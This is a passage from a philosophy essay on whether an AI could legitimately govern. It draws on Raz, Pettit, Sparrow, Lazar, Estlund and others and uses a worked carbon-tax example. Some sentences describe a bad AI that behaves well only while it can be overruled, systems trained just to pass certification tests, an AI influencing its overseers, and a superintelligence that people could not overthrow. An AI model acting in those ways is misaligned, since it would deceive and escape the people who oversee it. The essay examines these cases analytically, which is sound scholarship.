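Himma goes further and argues that even an infallible moral judge would create no duty to obey. A judge who tells people not to steal only reports a duty they already had. Similarly, he argues that someone who drives on the wrong side of the road does wrong by endangering people who rely on the rule, not by disobeying whoever made it. This argument seems too quick, since choosing the rules that everyone relies on is a large part of what governments do. But the traffic example does show that little of this work requires wisdom.

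Punishment needs a further justification. If a child steals from a neighbour, it is normally the child's parents who may punish the child, even though the neighbour is the victim. Himma says this is because the child owes the parents obedience. Similarly, an AI that fined hospitals for buying the wrong vaccine would need to show that the hospitals owed it obedience, and being right about the vaccine would not show that. He also objects that the normal justification thesis sets no limit on punishments. If people really ought not to park in front of fire hydrants, then under the thesis a government could execute them for parking there and still be legitimate.

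Finally, Himma imagines Coercia, a country whose officials require exactly what reason requires. They consider their subjects an inferior race and never listen to them, and the subjects would overthrow them if they could. Taken alone, the thesis implies that this government is legitimate, which Himma finds unbelievable. A defender of Raz can reply that his conditions are not always sufficient and that the independence condition protects some private choices. Neither reply explains why people are entitled to a hearing. Coercia is an imperfect model for AI rule, however, because an AI could govern without despising anyone.

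### Whether people could know that the AI had authority

Placani doubts that people could meet Raz's requirement that they know who has authority over them. She argues that the normal justification thesis gives them a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, which is not the same as a reason to believe that it is.

If there is a 45% chance that the manager's AI is good and the only danger is a wrong choice of vaccine, she will choose correctly 62.5% of the time by obeying it, compared with 60% on her own. So she has a reason to obey it even though she should believe it is probably bad. Raz could answer that anyone who knows an authority meets his conditions also knows that it is legitimate. That seems right, but the manager doesn't know that her AI meets them. She knows only that obeying it improves her chances of choosing correctly.

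People can also reasonably believe something without relying on it. Placani mentions an example by the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which someone believes that a very tall ladder is stable but checks it before relying on that belief, because a fall would be so bad. Similarly, a manager who was 80% sure that her AI was good would reasonably believe that it was, but she should not yet act on that belief if a bad AI could do the greater harm.

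Placani also objects that the independence condition requires people to compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves, when there may be no common scale. Suppose an AI would choose treatments that gave a dying patient four more months on average, but she wants to choose for herself. If nobody can say how many months that choice is worth, nobody can know whether the AI has authority over her treatment. Placani adds that it can be vague whether a decision is better at all. If an AI closed small village schools and opened larger ones in town, children might learn more but spend two hours a day on a bus. More data about buses and exam results would not necessarily settle whether this was an improvement. Neither problem is serious for most vaccine purchases, where few people value making the choice themselves and one product often clearly works better.

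Kirby asks whether people must believe that an authority meets Raz's conditions or only be able to find out. He finds support for both readings in Raz's work and thinks Raz needs both. Raz says that people who obey remain self-reliant because they use their own judgment to decide whom to obey. That is true only if they believe the authority is legitimate. But Raz also defends governments that promote a true view of the good life among citizens who reject it, and those citizens may not believe the government has this authority.

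These two readings would have very different consequences under AI rule. If belief is necessary, anyone who sincerely distrusts the AI is free of its authority, even if the distrust is unreasonable. If it is enough that people could find out, the AI may have authority over people who are certain it has none. Viehoff takes the second view, on which people must be able to identify the expert reliably but need not have done so.

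### Citizens who choose different experts

Viehoff accepts Raz's basic idea that authority can compensate for people's poor judgment, and uses it to argue against rule by experts. He says obedience can compensate only if people are better at identifying the right expert than at answering the original question, and usually they must be a good deal better.

Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that the manager has to pick between a good AI and a bad one. If the bad one were always wrong, she would have to pick the good one more than 67% of the time (0.6 ÷ 0.9) to improve on her own 60%. But if the bad one is right 40% of the time, she needs to pick the good one just over 40% of the time. With the greater harm, the figure is 88%. Viehoff's requirement is therefore too strict when a bad adviser does little damage, but reasonable when a bad ruler could do a lot.

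People can often identify experts in fields they know nothing about. Someone who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and someone who knows no medicine can see which doctor's patients recover. Viehoff thinks moral expertise is different, because people can judge an expert's past moral decisions only by using their own moral judgment. Political rulers need this kind of expertise because they decide what people should do all things considered. A doctor on a plane can tell a passenger how to revive someone, and the passenger already knows he should try, but a government also has to decide which aims are worth the sacrifices they require.

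In a country with many moral outlooks, people would therefore choose different experts. Suppose three AI systems recommend carbon taxes of £40, £90 and £150 a tonne. A man who drives long distances to work finds that the first system's answers usually match his considered judgments about fairness. An economist finds the same with the second, and a campaigner who worries about future generations finds the same with the third. Each might do better by following their chosen system than by deciding quickly alone. But no system would have authority over all three people, and the country can have only one tax rate. Even if some of them chose badly because they have poor moral judgment, there is still no system that all three can reliably identify.

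People might agree more easily on general qualities, such as a lack of bias. But Viehoff points out that many candidates may share such qualities, and that unbiased people can still judge badly. For example, three equally impartial AI systems could recommend three different taxes.

Citizens could also follow an expert without knowing why the expert deserves to be followed, as small children obey their parents just for being their parents. A country might have a custom of obeying whichever AI held a certain certificate. If only good systems could get the certificate, everyone would benefit and nobody would need to judge the AI's morals. Viehoff doubts that this would last in politics. People who want power will try to get the mark of authority without the expertise, and citizens who don't know what the mark is for won't notice when it no longer indicates expertise. For example, AI developers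 could train a system just to pass the certificate's tests.

### What a long record would add

A long record would answer part of Viehoff's argument. Suppose the manager starts with a 50% chance that her AI is good and then watches ten purchases whose results anyone can check. If the AI gets nine right, the chance that it is good rises above 99%, because a bad AI that is right only 40% of the time would do that well in fewer than one in 500 sets of ten purchases. People with very different moral views could draw the same conclusion from these figures.

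This works only if a bad AI's behavior reveals that it is bad. A bad AI that chose well for as long as ministers could overrule it would have the same record as a good one, so the chance that the system was good would stay at 50% after ten years or a hundred. A 50% chance would make obedience worthwhile if the worst outcome were a wrong vaccine, but not if the manager needed to be 88% sure. If such an AI instead had a 5% chance of revealing itself each year, the chance that the system was good would rise to about 82% after thirty years without an incident and about 89% after forty. Nobody knows whether 5% is right, and developers replace their models far too often for any system to stay the same for forty years. To reach 88% sooner, people would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works inside.

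A moral record is harder to use, but it still has some value. Viehoff notes that people often have to act before they have had time to think. If someone usually comes to agree with a friend after a few weeks of reflection, she has some evidence that the friend judges better under pressure. She could test an AI in the same way. But the test is worth little if the AI influences her reflection, as the AIs in AI 2027 influenced the Oversight Committee. Even from a fair test, each citizen would learn only which system matched their own considered judgment, so the man with the long drive and the campaigner might still choose different ones.

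As with the discount rate, parliament could avoid much of this difficulty by setting the aim itself. In Viehoff's example, citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease. If they can best do so by obeying the government's chief scientist, the scientist may have authority over them. Viehoff does not count this as a central case of political authority, because the scientist has not decided what the citizens' duty is. An AI with a long and well-checked record could be in the same position, and a hospital might then have to buy what the AI told it to buy. The AI could not gain authority over the aim of the carbon tax in this way.

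Viehoff also distinguishes the reason for obeying an office from the reason for appointing a particular person to it. People may have to obey a tax authority because the country needs one, and parliament may have some reason to appoint the most able candidate. The AI's record could help it get the job, but its authority would belong to the office and pass to whoever held the office next.

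## Decisions that citizens cannot understand

Suppose parliament creates an office for setting the carbon tax and appoints the AI to it, and the AI sets the tax at £87 a tonne, which is exactly right. A cement company asks why it has to pay £87 and not £60. A correct answer exists, but the company may be unable to understand it, for one of three different reasons.

People may see the figure but not how the AI reached it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) traces this opacity to three sources: companies keep their systems secret, the systems have too many interacting parts for anyone to understand as a whole, and machine learning finds patterns that even specialists can't interpret. A legislature could end the secrecy. COMPAS, the sentencing program in the *Loomis* case, is a simple statistical model, and Rost points out that its workings were inaccessible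 only because its developer claimed trade secret protection. Better tools for looking inside AI systems may remove some of the remaining opacity.

The AI may instead state its reasons in full, but they may be too complex to follow. It might publish a derivation of the tax with forty million steps, each depending on thousands of others. Nothing would be hidden, but no team of economists could ever grasp why the steps lead to £87. Rost calls this incomprehensibility and thinks better tools would not fix it.

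Or the AI may offer a simplified account that people can follow but not check. It might explain that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will do £143 of damage in fifty years, which at a discount rate of 1% a year is worth £87 now. Anyone can confirm with a calculator that 143 ÷ 1.01⁵⁰ is about 87. But the company can't check the £143, or tell whether this calculation had anything to do with the AI's decision. A system that had chosen £87 to help a favoured industry could have published the same explanation. This case is easy to overlook because people feel that they understand the decision. That feeling can be mistaken, as Lazar notes of believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory, who no doubt feel that they understand American politics.

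### Rawls and Habermas on justification

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls (1997) starts from the fact that citizens of a democracy hold many reasonable but conflicting views of life. He argues that political power therefore needs a justification in terms that all of them can understand and could accept. Estlund adapted this idea for his own acceptability requirement. If citizens can't follow an AI's reasons, they can't judge whether those reasons are acceptable.

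In Rost's summary of Rawls, power is legitimate when rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. This does not require every citizen to follow every tax calculation. A defender of AI rule could therefore say that citizens need only understand the law that lets the AI set taxes. This answer is fair for a narrow mandate but becomes weaker as the mandate grows, because an AI that decided about basic rights would be settling the questions on which Rawls thought citizens were owed reasons.

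Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with where a law comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, he holds that valid norms can emerge only from inclusive argument, free of coercion, in which everyone has equal standing. Everyone affected must also be able to accept the foreseeable consequences of following the norm.

An AI could pass Rawls's test and fail Habermas's. Suppose it gives an accurate, checkable, one-page justification for the £87 tax, but no citizen has argued about the tax or could have changed it. The reasons are accessible, but the tax did not come from deliberation, even if the AI correctly predicted what citizens would have agreed on. The reverse is also possible. Citizens might debate for a year, with everyone heard, and then vote to be bound by whatever rate the AI chose. That decision would come from deliberation, but if nobody could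 follow the AI's reasons for choosing £87, the rate would lack an accessible justification.

Rost thinks a superintelligent ruler would fail both tests, because its reasoning may be inaccessible and it takes no part in human communication. The claim about communication is doubtful, since language models already argue with people every day, though they don't have to live under the resulting decisions as citizens do. Rawls and Habermas are also closer than the two tests suggest. Weithman (2025), in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*, notes that Rawls implied a well-ordered society would be a deliberative democracy. Still, a better explanation might satisfy Rawls, while Habermas would also want citizens to have a say.

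### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Danaher argues that legitimate public decision procedures must let people both participate in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both, so it threatens legitimacy even when it improves results.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item on whatever shelf has space, so books may end up next to kitchen equipment. This wastes less space than the old arrangement, and workers know what it is for, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that government could gradually become like this as it adopts one useful system after another.

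Danaher thinks people need more than a rough idea of what a system does. If a program selects likely tax evaders, for example, taxpayers should be able to learn which factors it uses. To respect people as moral equals, he says, a government that coerces them must let them examine and challenge those factors, though not every technical detail. By this standard, "the AI finds the best rate" would not justify the carbon tax.

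Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, so a large enough improvement in results might justify some loss of understanding. He therefore does not conclude that governments should give up such systems. Defenders of AI rule could argue that its benefits outweigh this loss, and they would probably claim that those benefits were enormous.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only indirectly, by leading rulers to violate people's rights and their own obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov argues that standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force, and that critics need a new argument. But the people who put the AI in charge can still owe the cement company an explanation, even if the AI can't.

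### What those who rule through AI must explain

Lazar argues that they do owe one. He distinguishes three questions: what power is for, how rulers use it and who has the right to use it. Showing that £87 is the correct rate answers only the first. To answer the other two, those in power must meet a publicity requirement, under which a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine that the government is following proper procedures and has the authority to act.

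Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record of the result. The next day, one of the constables orders a resident to pick up some litter. The town meant to give the constable authority, but neither the constable nor the resident can establish that it did. He thinks the attempt to grant authority has failed.

Since the whole community authorises its rulers, he thinks rulers owe explanations mainly to that community, not just to the person a decision affects. This makes the duty easier to meet, because rulers need not explain every decision to everyone and can explain military secrets to elected representatives in private. They also do not have to explain the inner workings of an AI model, but they must show which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases the same way, and whether a small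 change in the data would have changed the answer. They must also identify the people responsible and trace their authority back to the public.

Such an explanation can expose serious faults without advanced research into interpreting neural networks. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, for example, an automated system sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay welfare benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the system averaged people's incomes under a rule that should not have been used.

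A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has three special features: trials can test the treatment, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Vaccine purchases share at least the first feature. The carbon tax lacks it, so justifying the tax depends more on explaining it.

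Another objection is that people don't really know why they make decisions either. Lazar answers that an official can show which evidence and procedures she used without analysing her private motives, and that an algorithmic system could in principle do the same. But an official's colleagues and opponents can check her account against what they saw. If an AI governed alone, perhaps nobody else would have seen how it made its decisions, and it would also write the records. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar accepts that a system beyond anyone's effective control may itself exercise power. There might then be no person who could give the explanation he requires.

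### Authorising a decision without knowing the reasons

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, denies that a vote for AI rule could take the place of an explanation. He imagines an AI called Landru that designs policies using data about the whole population's wishes. Its policies are much better than the politicians' own, so politicians start to adopt them. Then a politician overrules Landru, with bad results, and an angry public votes to let it make all future policy.

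Slater stipulates that Landru's laws are good and that well-informed citizens would have wanted them. He thinks something is still missing, because the citizens have not authorised them. An employer may feel wronged if her assistant orders furniture without asking, even if she was about to order the same furniture herself. Slater connects authorisation to autonomy, which he thinks groups can have as well as individuals. To be autonomous, a society must be responsible for the shape of its life, and it can't be responsible for policies if it knows nothing about them or the reasons for them.

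Slater concludes that the public must have a regular say and must be sufficiently informed when it does. The public could not authorise decisions from a system whose reasons were a mystery. He does not require every citizen to understand the AI's explanation directly, because some people could understand it and explain it to the others. This would help if the reasons were difficult, but not if nobody could follow them.

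He also leaves open how much detail people need. A general direction may sometimes be enough. A patient can consent to an operation without understanding each cut, provided she knows the risks and the alternatives. Similarly, citizens might knowingly authorise an AI to set a carbon tax between £60 and £110 for four years without following its reasons for choosing £87. They would know roughly what they had agreed to, unlike Landru's citizens, whose single vote covered every future policy on every subject.

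### Rulers whose minds are not like ours

Human governments may not meet these standards either. Most citizens can't follow a constitutional court's reasoning, a central bank's economic models or the statistics a regulator uses to approve a vaccine. If ordinary government is legitimate anyway, it may seem unfair to demand more of an AI.

Rost answers that theories of governance assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind. Theorists have never needed to state the assumption because it has always been true. A judge's 200-page opinion may be very hard to read, but a sufficiently diligent citizen could follow it. No amount of diligence would help citizens follow an AI's decisions if those decisions depended on mental operations that humans can't perform.

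But very few people read the 200 pages, so the public's ability to read them can't be the whole explanation. The losing side's lawyers read them, and dissenting judges point out weaknesses. A central bank publishes minutes, and the legislators who question its governor have their own economists. Outside statisticians can reanalyse a vaccine's trial data, and regulators in other countries may reach a different conclusion. In each case, people outside the institution who may want to prove it wrong can follow its reasoning. Rost's thesis is more convincing if it requires comparable minds somewhere in the community than if it requires every citizen to be able to follow the reasoning.

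Rost adds that these checks normally work separately. A central bank may explain itself badly but still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. If an AI is far more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to understand its reasons, judge its answers or tell when to replace it. The checks would then fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI independently.

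Rost expects a superintelligent ruler's reasons to be incomprehensible, since restricting it to reasoning that humans can follow would remove its advantage. That claim is too strong, because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Finding the two large primes whose product is a given 300-digit number may be extremely hard, but anyone who can multiply can check the result. Likewise, an AI might discover a cheaper way to make cement by methods nobody understands, and engineers could then test it. The restriction would remove the AI's advantage only where people couldn't check its answers either. People may be unable to check much of the carbon tax decision, since it depends on thousands of effects that interact over a century.

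Rost may also seem to assume the conclusion, because standards taken from democratic theory are likely to count against any superhuman ruler. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so not everything fails them. This shows that the standards can distinguish between institutions, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only outcomes matter.

### Whether other AI systems could do the checking

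If rival experts make a central bank's reasoning acceptable to people who can't follow it, rival AI systems might do the same for an AI ruler's reasoning. Rost assumes a single ruling system but acknowledges that several systems checking one another might change some of the results.

Danaher considers a version in which every citizen has a personal AI assistant to explain the government's algorithms. He doubts this would help much, because most people would depend on whoever built the assistant. They might also learn to defer to it. He cites chess played by teams of people and computers, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. *Beyond transparency* finds that two existing remedies, publishing how an algorithm works and telling people what would have changed its decision, similarly leave citizens relying on AI experts.

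Depending on experts is tolerable when they are independent of the ruler and of one another. Auditing systems with similar training might all miss the same errors, as copies of a single model would. People could test the auditors by planting errors in the ruling AI's calculations, but only errors that people could think of.

Auditors would help more if they had to say exactly where a calculation went wrong. One might report that the £143 is too high because the AI counted some flood damage twice. Economists who could never follow the whole derivation could check that claim. This method can let people check parts of a very complex decision, provided that at least one auditor is honest and the mistake is in a particular step.

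If all the auditors approve, the cement company has evidence that the rate is right but still doesn't know why. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) allows "credible substitutes" for reasons, but holds that a system's general framework must give reasons the public can understand, even if nobody can analyse each output. A reliable audit could be a good substitute for understanding the £143 figure, but it could not replace a reason for the discount rate, which is partly a moral choice.

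### What a justification of the carbon tax would contain

Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, proposes a standard for human officials. Their policy choices are democratically legitimate to the extent that they can support them with explanations that free and equal citizens with very different interests could reasonably accept. Together with Lazar's and Slater's requirements, this suggests that a public justification for the £87 tax should contain at least:

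- the law that allows the AI to set the rate, including its limits and expiry date;
- the aim of the tax, the discount rate and any other value judgments, with the names of the people or bodies that chose them;
- the evidence about climate damage and about how quickly firms can cut emissions, including important evidence that the AI rejected;
- the main steps from the evidence to £87, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, with the full calculation available to specialists;
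- the main alternatives, such as a £60 tax or a subsidy for cleaner cement, and the reasons against them;
- the effects on different groups, such as people who drive long distances to work, and proof that similar firms pay the same rate;
- the effect of changing uncertain assumptions;
- the independent auditors' reports, including their disagreements;
- the people who will hear a challenge and have the power to change the rate.

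The uncertain assumptions could change the tax a lot. In the simplified calculation, if the damage in fifty years might be anything from £100 to £200, the tax could be anything from £61 to £122, even if the discount rate stays at 1%. An explanation that gave only the £143 and the 1% would make the £87 tax look far more certain than it is.

This list requires little information about the AI's internal process. If economists can show that £87 follows from the evidence and from aims that parliament chose, the company has its answer, even if the AI first reached the figure differently. The process would still matter if the AI had selected the evidence to suit itself, which is one reason to publish what it rejected and let others look for what it left out. Publishing the full calculation and the audits would also make a simplified account much easier to check.

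Nobody could write such a justification if the AI's reasons were beyond all human understanding. Suppose £80 is the best tax rate that people can justify to one another, and the AI recommends £87 for reasons nobody can follow. Parliament could set the tax at £80 and accept that it might be slightly too low. In an epidemic, refusing an unexplained recommendation about a vaccine might lead to thousands of deaths, but people could at least test the vaccine and count the results.

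## Freedom and equality under a benevolent AI ruler

Suppose parliament lets the AI govern the whole country, and the AI turns out as well as its defenders hoped. It knows what is best for people and acts on it, and it explains the £87 carbon tax in terms the cement company can check. Nobody has a good complaint about any particular decision, but people might still have one about living under a ruler they could not control.

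### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit often starts from the case of a slave whose kind master lets him go where he likes. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, the slave is free for as long as his master leaves him alone. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explained that for the Romans, having a master was enough to make someone unfree. Pettit's theory of freedom, which he calls republican after the Roman republic, develops this idea.

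In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) builds the theory from single choices. Someone interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates a person in that choice by having the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never use it. For example, an employer may be able to fire a worker for speaking out about politics. If the employer decides to ignore what she says at election time, she can speak as she wishes, but only because the employer lets her.

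Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He thinks people have enough protection when they pass his "eyeball test", which means they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They can pass it even if a richer neighbour could inflict a trivial penalty on them.

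Every government interferes with its citizens. A carbon tax, for example, penalizes burning coal. Pettit argues that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) lists the conditions he sets for officials who use discretion. Citizens must have equal influence over the laws that bind the officials, and those laws must rest on reasons everyone can accept. Citizens must be able to contest decisions, abuses must be punishable, and the officials must be trustworthy by local standards. If the cement company loses its case under these conditions, Pettit would call the loss "tough luck" and see no sign that anyone was against the company.

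A benevolent AI could be trustworthy and give reasons everyone accepted, but citizens would have no influence over its laws and no way to force it to change them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* cites Pettit's standard of equally shared control as a reason not to replace voting with a highly capable AI. It adds that nobody can hold language models meaningfully accountable, because they are not morally responsible for what they produce.

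### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people, as a kind owner still dominates a pet. People would also have a strong incentive to please the AI in case it stopped being friendly. Sparrow therefore thinks that many researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from warnings like Minsky's by trying to work out how to make such an AI friendly.

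Sparrow considers an AI that acts much like a civil servant, asking people what they want, listening to their debates and then carrying out their wishes. He says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the ruler must justify what it does, and citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it would follow their wishes only because it chose to.

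Rost likewise argues that a legal power to override the AI is of little use if people lack the practical ability to exercise it. The usual republican remedy for a dominating institution is to reform it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost thinks there is nothing to reform when the domination comes from the gap in capability itself. That is plausible for an AI that runs the whole state, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a more capable AI dominates people only if it can use its capability to interfere with them or resist them. An AI could be far better than any human at choosing vaccines and still run on computers that a ministry can switch off.

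### An AI that cannot overstep its limits

Designers might try to remove the AI's arbitrary power by making it unable to act outside certain limits. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that cannot act against people from one that never wants to. Only the first would leave people free, because the second still has a master's power, like a slave owner who is too gentle ever to use his whip.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He adds that fixing its motives would make it more likely to follow a fixed idea of people's interests that those people did not share. He also wonders whether something incapable of certain desires would be an agent. Luck (2024) answers in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. This seems right, though an AI would presumably need to lack many more desires.

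Sparks and Jayaram go further and argue that an automated system cannot dominate anyone, because it has no will. A police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" can choose whom to search, which gives people a reason to be deferential. Drivers have no such reason to defer to a speed camera. Human officials have some discretion in how they apply laws, so Sparks and Jayaram think automation could realise the rule of law more completely than they can.

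This argument works well for systems that apply rules people have already made. If parliament enacts a formula for the carbon tax and a computer calculates a rate of £87, only parliament's will is involved. But defenders of hard synthocracy want the AI to rule because they think its judgment is better than any formula. An AI that weighs the interests of cement workers against those of people not yet born has at least as much discretion as a police officer. Philosophers may dispute whether it has a will, but firms would still have good reason to learn what influences its decisions.

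A system with no will of its own may still carry out someone else's. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank whose loan program encodes the bankers' interests. They think automation reduces domination only if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors everyone can accept.

So it matters who can change the limits. Suppose they confine the AI to a carbon tax between £60 and £110 a tonne. If the AI can change that range, the limits don't constrain it. If parliament can change it and the AI cannot, citizens still have their share of control. If the company that trains the AI can change it, the company is in the position of the kindly master, even if it never does so.

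If nobody could change the limits, no living person would have arbitrary power, but the people who set them would go on governing everyone else, perhaps long after their deaths. Sparks and Jayaram cite the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who thinks laws can dominate people by giving them a lower standing than others, even if no particular agent dominates them. A permanent AI constitution could do this to any group it put at a disadvantage.

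The width of the limits matters too. A cement plant that emits 500,000 tonnes a year would pay £30 million at the lowest permitted rate and £55 million at the highest. An AI that can choose any rate in between has considerable power over the plant, though much less than one that can also close it. People can therefore escape domination by an AI if they control its limits and keep them fairly narrow, but the AI is then closer to a delegate than to a ruler.

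### Whether some domination is acceptable

Luck thinks Sparrow's argument also applies to God. Many philosophers conceive of God as a perfectly good being who could interfere in anyone's life, and whom nobody could overthrow or meet as an equal. If people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate them, they should not want such a God to exist either. Anyone who would welcome this God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be completely free.

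Luck compares two imaginary futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and humanity decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In the first future, the AI cannot act against people's interests, so the attack goes ahead. In the second, the AI is able to act against their interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though its AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler that interferes only when interference is right.

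The example is about protecting others, since emissions harm people abroad and people not yet born. It therefore gives some support to an AI that could stop a country from wrecking the climate, but much less to one that decides which schools the country builds or how it looks after its old people. Luck also points out that parents dominate their children, and that the philosopher Anca Gheaus thinks good care requires this. But children come of age, as the subjects of an AI never would, and a court can remove them from bad parents.

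Luck agrees that people would be less free under a friendly AI, and he does not claim that it would be the right kind of ruler. In his argument, domination therefore remains a real drawback of AI rule, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

### Whether democracy spares people from being ruled

Democracy may have some of this problem too. In his earlier work, Estlund defended democracy's authority with the jury comparison and the acceptability requirement. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), he asks how strong the case for political equality remains if an unequal system would govern much better. He calls the hope that democracy could save people from being ruled against their will the "Holy Grail" of democratic theory, and doubts that anyone will find it. For example, a driver who voted against the carbon tax still has to pay it because other people voted for it.

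Jean-Jacques Rousseau's account of freedom gives democrats no objection in principle to AI rule. He held that citizens share a general will for the common good, and that obeying laws which express it is obeying one's own will. Estlund points out that, for Rousseau, voting is only the most reliable way to discover the general will. If an oracle could discover it better, people would be just as free under the oracle's laws, and a sufficiently wise AI could be that oracle.

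Pettit would reply that citizens who share control of the state are not under anyone's arbitrary power. Estlund isn't persuaded, because each citizen's share of control is tiny and the others can outvote her whenever they agree. He thinks democracy is better described as symmetrical subjection, in which nobody has a legal power over another person that the other lacks over them. If he is right, the objection to an AI ruler has to be that it has power over people who have no such power over it, not simply that they do not control it.

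### Equal citizens under a superior machine

*Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule* (Müller, 2023) describes the basic problem of political authority as reconciling people's liberty and moral equality with the fact that some of them rule over others. An AI ruler might seem to solve the equality part, since no person would rule over another.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that everyone has a claim not to stand in a "relation of inferiority" to another person. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks one person can be another's inferior by being under the other's power, having less power than the other over third parties, or receiving less regard for no good reason. The difference must also show in how people behave or feel, as when the stronger person uses or welcomes their power, or the weaker person submits with fear or gratitude.

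In Estlund's simplified version of Kolodny's case for democracy, people have a right against broad social hierarchy, and undemocratic rule is or produces such a hierarchy, so people have a right against undemocratic rule. The second premise is easy to accept if the ruler is a king or a class of experts, but much less obvious if the ruler is a machine. Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another, and that ranking an individual below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. On this view, citizens would not be inferior to an AI ruler, just as they are not inferior to the central bank.

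AI rule could make people more equal. Ministers, judges and tax inspectors now have power that their neighbours lack, and an AI could take over all of it. Sparks and Jayaram make this argument about automated administration, which they think removes some human hierarchy without adding any.

People would remain equal under the AI only as long as none of them had more control over it or more access to it than others did. If 300 engineers could adjust its values, they would outrank everyone else in the ordinary way. If the AI regularly consulted some people and never others, those it consulted would have more influence over everyone else and probably more status. An AI with good intentions might try to prevent this, for example by choosing whom to consult by lottery.

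Kolodny's restriction to natural persons may also be too convenient for defenders of AI rule. It is odd to rank a person below a committee because a committee is not a member of society, but a single AI that talked to people every day, remembered them and granted or refused their requests would be much more like one. Kolodny traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals, and people could well come to feel that they were in a pecking order with such an AI at the top. They would all have the same place in it, however, and being the equal of every other human being is worth a lot, even to someone who feels inferior to the machine.

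Thomas Christiano, another defender of democracy, has a different requirement, which Rost summarises as the view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. According to Estlund, Christiano values equal power over political outcomes because it publicly acknowledges that the system gives equal regard to everyone's interests. Under an AI ruler, people would have equal power only in the sense that they all had none. That kind of equality would do little to acknowledge their interests, since a state that gave nobody a fair trial would also be treating its citizens alike.

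The AI might still give everyone's interests equal regard, but people would find this hard to confirm, because opposite decisions could each come from an honest attempt to treat people as equals. Suppose a tax would cost each of 10,000 people in the countryside £300 a year and bring each of 40,000 people in a city cleaner air worth £100 a year. If a pound counts the same for everyone, the costs are £3 million and the benefits £4 million, so the tax should go ahead. If the country people are poorer and a pound matters twice as much to them, their loss counts as £6 million, so the tax should not go ahead.

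A woman in the countryside who loses £300 can read the AI's explanation and see how it weighed her interests. But she cannot make her own estimate of them count in the decision equally with everyone else's. A vote lets her do that, and she needs no theory of welfare to see that the count treats her as an equal. She may still be outvoted by city dwellers who ignore her interests completely. Christiano's requirement still gives her a good reason to want a vote, but it doesn't establish how much worse a decision she should accept in order to have one.

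### How large a gap could justify

Estlund approaches that question through paternalism. Adults normally have a right to make their own choices even if someone else would choose better. Parents may overrule young children because they are not competent and their mistakes could be serious. Estlund calls this the competence gap. He suggests that the right not to live under one-way political power may have a similar exception, since that would explain why countries deny children the vote.

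A superior AI might surpass adults by more than adults surpass children, but Estlund doubts that the size of the gap is enough to justify its authority over them. There is probably also a level of competence above which nobody, however much more competent, may overrule a person. A competent forty-year-old keeps the right to choose her own job even if a brilliant careers adviser could choose better. Likewise, a reasonably competent electorate would not become comparable to a child because someone had built a more intelligent machine.

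But voters also choose for other people. Someone who refuses a vaccine mainly risks his own health, while a parliament that buys a bad one risks everyone's. Estlund therefore thinks the claim to a share in ruling is far weaker than the claim to run one's own life. He does not conclude that experts should govern, and he thinks democrats may have a good answer to this objection. He insists only that they need one, because anyone who argues from equality must eventually say how much injustice or suffering people should accept for its sake.

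### A people's moral record

Donahue thinks the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule, and that the real flaw in epistocracy is something else. The objections about rank and class prejudice are weaker against AI rule, because an AI is not a fellow citizen and belongs to no social class.

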